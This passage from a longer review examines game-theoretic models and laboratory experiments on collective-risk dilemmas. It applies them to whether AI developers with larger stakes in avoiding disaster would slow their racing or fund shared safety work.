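In all these models every player has the same wealth and decides once per game. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) restored the ten rounds of the original laboratory game, so simulated players could respond to what the group had paid so far. When the risk was high, groups met the target more than 80% of the time, and the strategy of paying nothing in the first half of the game and a full fair share in the second won out over paying steadily from the start. However, waiting is dangerous when players don't know the exact target. In one set of simulations, moderate uncertainty about the target reduced the success rate from 95% to 80%, and greater uncertainty reduced it to 50%. In this model too, smaller groups began contributing at lower levels of risk.

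The same two researchers then gave some players more wealth than others in *Under high stakes and uncertainty the rich should lend the poor a helping hand* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2014). As Chen and colleagues summarise the main result, rich players make up for what poor players fail to contribute, but only when their own outside assets are worth protecting. Their contributions also sustain cooperation under a certain degree of uncertainty. This supports the idea that a diversified technology company might pay for safety work that smaller rivals neglect, provided a disaster would also harm its other businesses.

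The number of possible losses also seems to matter. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* presents a later model with rich and poor players. The rich contributed more than 60% of their initial wealth when the game contained several possible losses and each would take a large fraction of what players had. They also contributed more when facing several possible losses than when facing one, even if each would take a fifth or less. A series of moderate AI accidents might therefore lead a rich developer to invest more in shared safety than the prospect of one catastrophe would.

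In the models so far, players know the risk. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, some players pay to learn the risk and contribute only if it exceeds the level they will tolerate. These players raised the population's cooperation when information was cheap and their tolerance was low. When their tolerance was high, the population cooperated less than it would have if every player had either always contributed or always free-ridden. In that case, a higher price for information increased cooperation, because it drove out players who usually kept their money after learning the risk.

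A low tolerance for risk helps the group, but natural selection in the model favoured informed players with a moderate tolerance of about 50%. Adding a further asset, which the paper does not include, should favour a lower tolerance. In the paper's example, a pivotal player with only the endowment breaks even at a 10% risk, but would break even at 5% with an additional asset of the same size. This suggests that a larger stake and better measurement of danger would work well together. Without the larger stake, better measurement could reassure developers into doing less.

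### What survives without imitation

AI developers are a handful of companies with lawyers and forecasters, and they do not copy random neighbours as the players in these models do. A more basic problem is that imitation sustains contributions in these models only when players can compare different groups. Within one group, a contributor and a free rider share success or failure, and the free rider is always richer by c.

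In Chen and colleagues' equations for finite populations, Z players form random groups of N. The benefit of contributing that affects imitation is proportional to (Z − N)/(Z − 1), the chance that two given players are in different groups. With groups of five, that chance is 92% in a population of 50, 56% in a population of ten and zero in a population of five. If five developers make up the entire industry and copy whichever of them is doing best, they end up contributing nothing, however much they have at stake.

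Imitation also requires experience of failure. Players in the models compare average payoffs, which include the losses from disasters, but real companies can compare only what has happened so far. Before the first disaster, every company that skimped on safety looks successful, and its accounts don't reflect a larger stake. The stake can therefore influence developers before a disaster only if they respond to forecasts of loss, which a company that calculates does better than one that imitates.

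Much of the mathematics also applies to players who reason about the game, because the mixed states are also equilibria among such players when they all use the same strategy. A larger stake therefore still raises the best of these equilibria, and small groups still have an advantage. Nöldeke and Peña prove this advantage for a fixed threshold. They also recall Palfrey and Rosenthal's argument that when the threshold grows in proportion to the group, mixed equilibria disappear in large enough groups.

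The tipping point still applies to AI companies, as a threshold in how likely each company thinks its rivals are to contribute. In Chen and colleagues' example, a company with an asset of 100 should keep its money if it thinks each rival has less than a 29% chance of contributing. With an asset of 400, the threshold is 15%. A company moves past the threshold when it has a reason to expect more of its rivals, such as a public commitment. The random errors that eventually lead a population of 50 to cooperate have no counterpart among five companies, and the results about moving assets around a grid have no obvious counterpart when all the companies face the same disaster.

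The minimum asset of b/3 does not carry over to AI developers either, and here the evolutionary models overstate how much must be at stake. The minimum arises because the models assume that players cannot tell who is supposed to contribute. Nöldeke and Peña acknowledge that this assumption fails when the same players meet repeatedly, as the leading developers do. In Chen and colleagues' example, a player with no additional asset at stake still loses 20 on average if the group fails, while contributing costs 10. Three developers who had agreed to contribute would therefore each want to keep the agreement.

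In *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues simulated players who learn from their own results instead of copying others. They found that both unequal wealth and differing assessments of the risk can still reduce cooperation and increase the group's losses. AI developers differ in both wealth and how they assess the risk. Raising everyone's stake by the same amount would make their wealth at risk somewhat more equal, but a company that thinks the danger is negligible would still see little reason to pay for shared safety.

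## Formal models of AI developers who share a risk of disaster

The games discussed so far leave out the fact that a cautious AI developer falls behind its rivals. Economists have modelled races that include this disadvantage, along with a disaster that ruins every competitor. In some of these models a larger shared loss makes restraint possible, but in one it has no effect on the decision to go first.

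*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Each team chooses its precautions only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

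### When two firms would both gain by slowing down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between zero and one. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. Its probability per unit of time (the hazard rate) may rise as the gap widens. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay risky until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

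Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Development has no direct cost, so the downside of caution is slower growth and, if the rival keeps advancing, a worse position.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the safety threshold. If both pace at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is never any risk. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard begins. Let ρ be the rate at which they discount future profits, and λ the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth what it is actually worth. Per unit of current profit, the two outcomes are worth:

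- pacing: 1/[ρ − g(α − β)]
- racing: 1/[ρ − (α − β) + λ]

Joint pacing is therefore at least as good as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, and time measured in years, profits grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace. Both prefer pacing only once the effective hazard reaches 5% a year. At a steady hazard of 3% a year, both would rather race, even though racing would then carry a 26% chance of disaster within ten years.

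Lost profit is the only stake in the model, so here too a developer whose wealth grows only through AI becomes no more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms internalised any of the losses to society, and that there would then be fewer conditions under which both firms always race.

An outside asset that the disaster would destroy has a similar effect, according to arithmetic that is not in the paper. With a discount rate of 15% and a constant hazard, an AI business that paces in the example above is worth ten times its current annual profit. If each firm also has an outside asset of the same value, the hazard at which pacing becomes the better outcome falls from 5% to 3.4%. If the asset is five times as large, it falls to 1.7%. But the effect fades because AI profits keep growing and the asset does not. At a hazard of 4%, the smaller asset makes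 permanent pacing better than permanent racing for about thirteen years, after which racing is better again. A bond meant to support pacing would therefore have to grow with the AI business.

### From preferring restraint to practising it

The firms may not choose the outcome they both prefer. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm responds to the current levels of capability and safety, and neither could gain by changing its strategy at any point. They find three regions. The last two columns apply their cutoffs to g = 0.5 and two strengths of rivalry, both with α − β = 0.1.

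| Effective hazard | Equilibrium behaviour | α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | α = 0.6, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | below 5% | below 5% |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 5% to 10% | 5% to 30% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | above 10% | above 30% |

The lower cutoff equals the break-even point for joint pacing because a firm can always get at least the joint racing payoff by racing alone. When the firms are tied, a firm that races alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same risk as if both had raced and earns at least as much. No firm will keep pacing if pacing is worth less than the joint racing payoff.

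The upper cutoff depends on α alone, because it concerns a firm already ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the leader slows from full speed to g on the threshold, it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth and escapes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Once the hazard is high enough to make slowing down worthwhile, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, tied firms are in much the same position as two players who must both contribute. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, since a rival that races will push the frontier past the threshold anyway. In one of the paper's examples, if the rival races throughout, even a firm with a small lead earns less by slowing down until the rival catches up (0.3396 per unit of initial profit) than by racing at once (0.3448). The firms can sustain pacing in this middle region if each is ready to race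 forever once the other departs from the plan to pace.

A larger outside stake would lower both cutoffs, so it might move two firms from a region where pacing is impossible to one where it depends on what each expects the other to do. Where rivalry is fierce, though, ruling out racing would take a far larger stake. Even firms that follow the pacing strategy will race if safety starts too far behind, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

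In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but the rate of that progress, g, is fixed, so neither firm can spend money to raise it. Their results about stakes therefore apply to restraint and don't show whether a firm would pay for alignment research.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A threat to resume racing works only if each firm notices when the other departs from the plan. In an extension of the model, a firm keeps a new capability internal for a fixed time before deploying it. The capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible only after deployment, so a firm can use the delay to race unobserved. Once its rival responds, both firms move at top speed, which makes the lead permanent.

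Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. For the weaker rivalry in the table, with a discount rate of 15% and a constant hazard of 7%, the paper's formula implies that firms can keep pacing with a lag of up to 4.7 years. That limit falls to about one year if the hazard is 5.5%. With the fiercer rivalry and a hazard of 7%, it is about nine months, because a hidden lead is worth much more. An outside asset at risk should lengthen these limits, since a firm that cheated would also expose that asset to the race that follows. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator from METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models.

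The extension assumes that an AI model is harmless until its developer deploys it. If an undeployed model could cause the disaster, a firm that built one in secret would face that risk sooner, but so would a rival that still believed both firms were pacing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, examines slow detection from another side. In its model, stopping is irreversible and the danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from advancing while its rival stands still. That point can come very late, since firms whose profits would grow by 20% a year in this way may continue until the hazard is 20% a year. If a firm also had an outside income equal to its AI profit, and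 would lose it in the same disaster, the proportional gain would halve, and so would the hazard at which the firm stops once its rival has stopped.

If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes, which is certain to happen eventually. Doubt about the rival's rationality has a similar effect. In a stationary version of the model, where each firm would rather stop at once if the other did too, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. A larger stake gives a firm little more reason to stop if it is convinced its rival never will, because the rival will keep advancing the frontier anyway.

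More transparency isn't always better. Faster detection also reduces what a developer loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate trust, this can eliminate the early-stopping equilibrium, though still faster detection restores it. *Racing to the precipice* reached a more pessimistic result, in which the risk rises as teams learn more about each other. The results probably differ because teams in that model choose only once, so they can use information to work out how much safety they must sacrifice to win, but not to reward a rival for slowing down.

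### What a winner's prize adds

Profits in these models change smoothly with each firm's position, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a prize for commercial leadership. Three developers go through a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research, and the rest to customers. If any developer causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything they would have had at the end of the period. Otherwise, each receives a secure value and one also wins the prize. The earlier a developer reaches the end of the takeoff, the better its odds of winning.

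Slower development gives safety research more time, so in the baseline each month of delay reduces the total hazard. Gan calculates how large that reduction must be before a developer accepts one more month. Under a common rule that binds all three, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, which is just the monthly discount rate. A developer that decides for itself requires 8.3%, made up of three parts:

- Discounting adds 0.25%, since every developer prefers its money sooner.
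- The hazard externality adds 0.50%, because each developer bears only a third of the hazard its own speed creates for the industry.
- The contest adds 7.5%, because arriving earlier takes winning chances away from the other two.

The effects on speed are large. The table gives Gan's results for each combination of forces. The length of the second case is calculated from the paper's formula.

| | Hazard reduction required per month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
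|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the added risk attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two estimates is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

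The 18 months and the 75% come from a hypothetical worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the developers choose to spend half their computing power on research. The 7.5% is therefore how much the contest would have to contribute to explain the assumed speed, and nobody has measured it.

The model's results about stakes depend less on these numbers. A catastrophe destroys both the secure value and the prize, but increasing them has opposite effects. In the baseline, the prize is three times one developer's secure value. If the secure value triples, capability research falls from 50% to 8% of computing power and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If the prize triples instead, research rises to its maximum of 95% and the probability rises to 81%. Doubling both changes neither research nor the probability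 of catastrophe. The same distinction appears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a two-player model in which the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. When the winner's advantage W is small, both players have a lot to protect whoever wins, but when W is 1, the loser gets nothing.

Even an enormous secure value would not make Gan's developers as careful as a common rule would. The probability of catastrophe would fall to about 12%, as it does without the contest, and stay there. The developers collect the secure value only when they arrive, so a larger one makes them more impatient as well as more careful. Wealth they already hold would not make them more impatient. The paper does not include such wealth, but if it is added to Gan's payoffs, an asset worth as much as everything a developer expects from the takeoff period would halve the required reduction to about 4.1%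 a month. Lowering it to the 0.25% of the original common rule would take an asset 32 times as valuable.

The effect also depends on whose stake rises. If a single developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of the one the rule would achieve if it bound every developer.

Some of the benefit of safety spending is lost in a similar way. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 54%, because developers use the added protection to go faster. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed lowers it to 4%. Persuading developers to pay for shared safety may therefore achieve less than it seems to, unless something also limits their speed.

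These results depend on safety knowledge building up quickly enough to make delay worthwhile. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only lengthen developers' exposure to dangerous models. Developers would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, and a larger stake would give them a reason to hurry.

### A shared loss that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an unlimited shared loss may fail to deter. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and the leader gains an asset worth V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

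- leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- follower: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Leading is better than following whenever pV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose p = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100. Each player would rather lead than follow if the asset is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the asset is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". With an asset worth 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower to lose 20, so both hurry to deploy even though each expects a loss. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper limit to 262.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so the race becomes much worse for both players and neither gains a reason to leave it.

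The algebra is sound, but the result depends on what a player expects if it holds back. Tan's follower assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 6, and a larger D would then strengthen the case for waiting. Tan accepts that the starting point matters, and contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). In that model, the players decide before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can likewise see each other slow down and respond. A shared loss can deter developers who believe that their own restraint will affect what their rivals do, but not those who expect their rivals to deploy anyway.

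The cancellation also applies only to the choice between leading and following. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe system improves with time, and players cannot buy more safety. Suppose the leader in the example could pay to raise p from 0.8 to 0.9. Its own expected loss would fall by 10 if D is 100, and by 100 if D is 1,000. So a player determined to go first would still have a reason to spend more on safety as the shared stake grows.

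Larger stakes create a worse problem when each player thinks its own system is the safer one. If a player believes its system is five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, then going first averts an expected loss of 0.05D, which is 5 when D is 100 and 50 when D is 1,000. The larger figure far exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even for an asset worth nothing. Both players may believe this, though at most one can be right, and a larger collective contingency would then speed up the race.

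Tan's remedies treat the leader and the follower differently. A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system does not cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 200, twice the disaster cost D, raises the asset value needed for deployment from 12.5 to 62.5, the threshold that a planner who counted both players' losses would choose. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize has the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty still raises the threshold somewhat. For the timing of deployment, individual liability therefore works better than a collective contingency in this model.

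In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a successor to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, firms choose how to divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

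A larger shared loss would not drive firms out of this race either, since leaving would not protect them. It should, however, change how the remaining firms divide their resources, because a firm's own safety work reduces the danger if it wins. In this model, competitors slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, and all of them can end up better off. A stake that visibly committed one firm to caution might therefore restrain others too.

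Gan's model gives less reason to count on that response. Near the point where all developers move at the same speed, rivals also slow down when one developer slows slightly, but only if the prize is large compared with the secure value. If the prize is comparatively small, they speed up. The baseline with three developers lies exactly on the boundary between these cases. Raising the secure value for everyone would slow the industry as a whole, but rivals would then speed up slightly if one developer slowed a little further on its own.

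## Laboratory experiments with people's own money at risk

The models so far all assume a way that players choose, such as calculating or copying whoever does well. Experimenters can drop that assumption by paying people to play the game. Their results give some support to the idea that people cooperate more when failure would cost them more, but very few experiments vary only the stake.

### Higher risks and larger stakes

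In 2008, 30 groups played Milinski and colleagues' original game, in which six players with €40 each had to contribute a total of €120. A fair share was €20, or €2 a round, but players could give €0, €2 or €4 in any round. Groups that fell short faced a 90%, 50% or 10% risk of loss. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none of ten at 10%.

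The stake was €40 throughout, and only the risk of losing it changed. The results still bear on stakes because stake and risk are interchangeable for players who care about average payoffs. If nobody gave anything, a player could expect to lose €36 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 10%, while a fair share of the target cost €20. Refusing to give was therefore sensible at a 10% risk and made no difference on average at 50%. At 90%, players kept €20 each if they gave their fair shares and met the target, compared with an average of €4 if nobody gave, yet half of the groups failed. The samples are small. Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts, gives a probability of about 3% that a gap at least as wide as five successes against none would arise by chance, and about 14% for five against one.

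A 2011 version of Milinski's game is the most relevant to the question of stakes because it separates the money players can spend from the money they can lose. Rich players had €40 to spend and another €60 at stake, while poor players had €20 to spend and €30 at stake. The target was again €120. A group that missed it had a 90% chance of losing the money at stake, but its members kept any spending money they had left. All eight groups of rich players reached the target, and all eight groups of poor players missed it.

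| Players | Expected loss if nobody gives | Fair share | Fair share as a part of spending money | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, 10% risk | €4 | €20 | half | 0 of 10 |
| Original game, 50% risk | €20 | €20 | half | 1 of 10 |
| Original game, 90% risk | €36 | €20 | half | 5 of 10 |
| Later version, poor players | €27 | €20 | all | 0 of 8 |
| Later version, rich players | €54 | €20 | half | 8 of 8 |

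The last two rows are not proof that larger stakes work, because the expected loss exceeded the fair share in both kinds of group, so a poor player who was pivotal also had good reason to pay. But a fair share took everything the poor players could spend. Six poor players had exactly the €120 needed between them, so the group failed if even one of them had €2 left at the end. Rich groups could make up for several such lapses.

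The larger stake may still have helped. Compared with universal refusal, success was worth €34 on average to a rich player and €7 to a poor one. But rich players also had more to spend, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the stake from that of ability to pay. A clean test, which neither this experiment nor the later ones provided, would give everyone the same spending money and vary only the further sum at stake.

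Other groups in the 2011 experiment also had to collect €60 by the end of round five. If they missed this early target, each remaining round carried a 20% chance of an event that would take 10% of both sums. More than half of the poor groups met the early target, and three of nine reached the final one, although they had no more money to spend than poor groups without an early target. In mixed groups, rich players made up for what poor players failed to give, which did not happen without the early target. The threat of a modest loss soon may therefore be more persuasive than the threat of a large one at the end. However, the early target also gave players a date and an amount to aim for, and the experiment does not show whether the threat or the goal mattered.

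### When some players have more to lose than others

Equilibrium analysis suggests that the players with the most to lose will pay the most. Waichman and colleagues tested this by holding the group's total exposure constant and changing how it was spread among the players. In their experiment, 510 German students played Milinski and colleagues' game with a two-thirds risk of loss. In some groups, every player stood to lose 75% of their remaining money. In others, three players stood to lose 90% and three 60%. The expected loss from giving nothing was €20 in the equal groups, and €24 or €16 in the unequal ones.

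The researchers expected the equal groups to do better because they had only one obvious way to share the cost. But 38% of the equal groups succeeded, compared with 67% of the groups with unequal losses (p = 0.06). This result is the opposite of the prediction and comes from only 21 groups of each kind, so it is a reason to repeat the experiment rather than evidence that inequality helps.

In the successful groups, the more exposed players paid 52% of the total cost, well below the 60% required for equilibrium if players care only about average payoffs. Half of all players in these groups gave exactly €2 in the first round, just as in the equal groups, and nobody gave the amount that matched their exposure.

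Differences in spending money had a much larger effect. When three players had €48 and three had €32, the richer ones paid 61% of the total in successful groups, almost exactly in proportion to their wealth. In a fourth condition, the richer players also had a smaller share of their money at risk, 60% compared with 90% for the poorer players. Each player's expected loss was then €19.20, or €115.20 for the whole group. This was less than the €120 the group needed to raise, so players who cared only about their expected earnings would have given nothing. Even so, 59% of these groups succeeded, and the richer players again paid 60%. The groups seem to have considered what each member could afford and largely ignored what each might lose.

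Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, in *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster* (2025), found players similarly indifferent when the risk of loss varied instead of the amount. Players in groups of four had £10 each, and each group needed to contribute £24 in total. If the group failed, its two "resilient" players had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money, and its two "vulnerable" players a 90% chance. A fair share was £6. A player who gave nothing in a group that failed would lose £5 on average if resilient and £9 if vulnerable. Resilient players nevertheless gave £5.18 on average and vulnerable players £5.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

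The way players acquired their exposure mattered more than how large it was. In some groups, the two players who did best at an arithmetic task became the resilient ones, while in others a lottery chose them. 76% of the lottery groups reached the shared target, compared with 40% of the groups that had competed for the same target. Both kinds of player gave less after a competition, perhaps because the winners felt they had earned their safety and the losers resented their position. The researchers enlarged their sample from 12 groups per condition to about 20 after the first round of data collection, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. If the effect carries over to companies, a developer that believes it earned its low exposure through prudence may be less willing to pay for everyone's protection.

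Exposure did make a difference in some other experiments. Malthouse and colleagues cite one by Reindl in which players with more to lose contributed more, although groups with unequal exposure succeeded no more often than groups with equal exposure. Waichman and colleagues review another in which 87% of groups succeeded with equal wealth and 62% with unequal wealth. When the poorer players also faced the higher risk, cooperation collapsed, because the rich gave a smaller proportion of their money when their own risk was lower. The same arrangement did little harm in Waichman and colleagues' own experiment. The earlier experiment varied the chance of a loss, which players may notice more than the share of their money they would lose. However, Malthouse and colleagues also varied the chance and found almost no effect.

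On balance, raising the danger for everyone seems to change behaviour more reliably than raising it for some players relative to others. This may be because a shared danger changes what players expect of each other, whereas under unequal danger the most obvious bargain is still to split the cost equally or in proportion to wealth. If companies behave the same way, requiring only the richest developer to risk more would not necessarily make it pay more. Requiring all developers to risk more might work better, because each would know that the others also had more to lose.

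Wealthier players can also pay others to contribute. *It's not just Charity* (Kempa, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants in groups of four, who would lose everything with 90% probability if their group failed. Players differed in wealth and in how much it cost them to contribute. In some groups, the rich could vote to transfer part of their money to the poor, who could contribute at lower cost. This raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points, and the rich ended up better off on average, because the lower chance of disaster was worth more to them than the money they gave away. A wealthy developer that finances safety work at a smaller rival may be making a similar exchange, provided the money does not help the rival compete.

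### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in the games described so far knew exactly how much their group had to raise. AI developers do not know how much safety work would prevent a catastrophe, or how bad the catastrophe would be. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared the effects of these two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm to cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much their group had to raise.

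The two researchers then measured the effect of different amounts of uncertainty about the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the experiment in detail. Players in groups of ten each had €11 to spend and another €20 set aside. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15 of the money set aside. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups. In the others, it was drawn at random from a range centred on 150, with every number equally likely.

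The middle column of the table shows what one more €1 chip was worth to its buyer, counting both the €0.05 and the reduced chance of losing €15.

| Number of chips required | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it is the 150th chip, otherwise €0.05 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
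| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups stopped succeeding once an extra chip was worth less to its buyer than the €1 it cost. When the threshold could fall anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each chip lowered the risk by only one percentage point, so no player's contribution ever clearly decided the outcome. The chip was still worth €2 to the group, so the players faced a free-rider problem instead of a coordination problem. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't create this problem, because the threshold is still known exactly and a player who cares about averages can use the average loss.

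A larger stake could in principle compensate for the uncertainty. By the same calculation, a €1 chip is worth buying when the possible loss, divided by the width of the range, is at least €0.95, so the required stake grows in proportion to that width. Each player would need €19 at risk for a range 20 chips wide and €95 for one 100 chips wide, and €95 is more than six times what players in the experiment stood to lose. It may be cheaper to narrow the range, for instance through research on which safety measures work, than to put several times as much of the developers' wealth at risk.

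An unknown threshold creates the same incentives as a known risk that falls gradually with each contribution. Waichman and colleagues review an experiment by Brown and Kroll that tested gradual risk directly. Among groups with equal wealth, 60% reached the target when missing a known threshold carried a fixed probability of loss, and 25% did when the probability depended on how much the group had contributed. Among groups with unequal wealth, the share fell less, from 70% to 55%.

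Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose once and then learned the result. Real developers would learn more about the danger as they went along, so Hurlstone and colleagues gave 40 groups of six Australian participants the ten-round game. Each player had $40 and would lose 90% of whatever was left if the group fell short of a threshold. Ten groups knew the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After round five, ten of these thirty groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten that it was between $108 and $132.

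| Information about the threshold | Average group total | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | $124 | 70% |

A precise warning halfway through the game raised contributions substantially, whereas a vague one made little difference. The increase in total contributions was statistically clear, but the rise in the success rate from 30% to 70% was not, because each condition had only ten groups. Even after the precise warning, only 20% of groups gave the $132 (just $22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

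These groups also gave far more than self-interest alone would predict. In the researchers' simplified model, a group facing the widest range would give about $11 in equilibrium, but the actual average was $101. The collapse was therefore less severe here than in the experiment with chips, perhaps because players in this longer game could see and respond to one another's contributions. Uncertainty about the threshold still caused most groups to fail, but people kept contributing.

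### What players can do by talking

In most versions of the game, players can see what others have given but cannot discuss what they will give next. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues added a very limited form of communication in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011). Forty groups of six German students played for ten rounds with a target of €120 and a 50% risk of losing everything they had left if they missed it. A computer made the contributions in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it took €2 per round from each player. In the rest, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the first three began round four with €28 each and the others with €40.

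In half of the groups of each kind, players could make non-binding pledges after rounds three and seven about how much they intended to give. Without pledges, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups succeeded. With pledges, seven equal groups and six unequal groups did. The improvement among unequal groups was marginally significant (p = 0.085). Players broadly kept their word. In the unequal groups, they pledged €32.60 in total for the last three rounds and gave €31.80.

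Pledges made groups more likely to succeed, even though players had the same amount to lose and cooperation paid very little. Each player in an equal group could expect €17 if everyone stopped contributing after round three, compared with €20 if the group succeeded. Early signals mattered most where wealth was unequal. In round four, rich players gave €3.17 on average in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Poor players did not make up the difference when rich players held back. In successful groups, contributions were even by the end because rich players had made up for contributing nothing at the start.

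A comparison across experiments suggests that pledges may have a large effect. Milinski and colleagues' players faced a 90% chance of losing all their remaining money, while Hurlstone and colleagues' players faced a certain loss of 90%. In both experiments, the expected loss from giving nothing was 36 and the target was 120, in euros in the first and Australian dollars in the second. Five of ten groups reached the target in the first experiment and nine of ten in the second, where players could propose a group target and pledge their own contributions. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the country and the certainty of the loss, so pledges may account for only part of the gap.

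In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, groups that did not know the threshold could make the same proposals and pledges, but 70% of them still fell short of $120. Communication helps players agree on who will do what, but not on how much is enough when none of them knows the threshold. Five AI developers can talk to each other more easily than six anonymous students can, within the limits of competition law, but they know much less about where the threshold lies.

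### Buying protection for oneself

In the experiments so far, a player could avoid disaster only if the whole group succeeded. In many real problems, people can also protect themselves alone, for example by building a flood wall around their own house instead of a dam for the village. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) studied 50 groups of four players, who had 90 units each on average. A joint investment of 180 units protected everyone. In some rounds, players could instead protect only themselves for 75, 65, 55 or 45 units. Anyone without protection lost all the units they had not invested.

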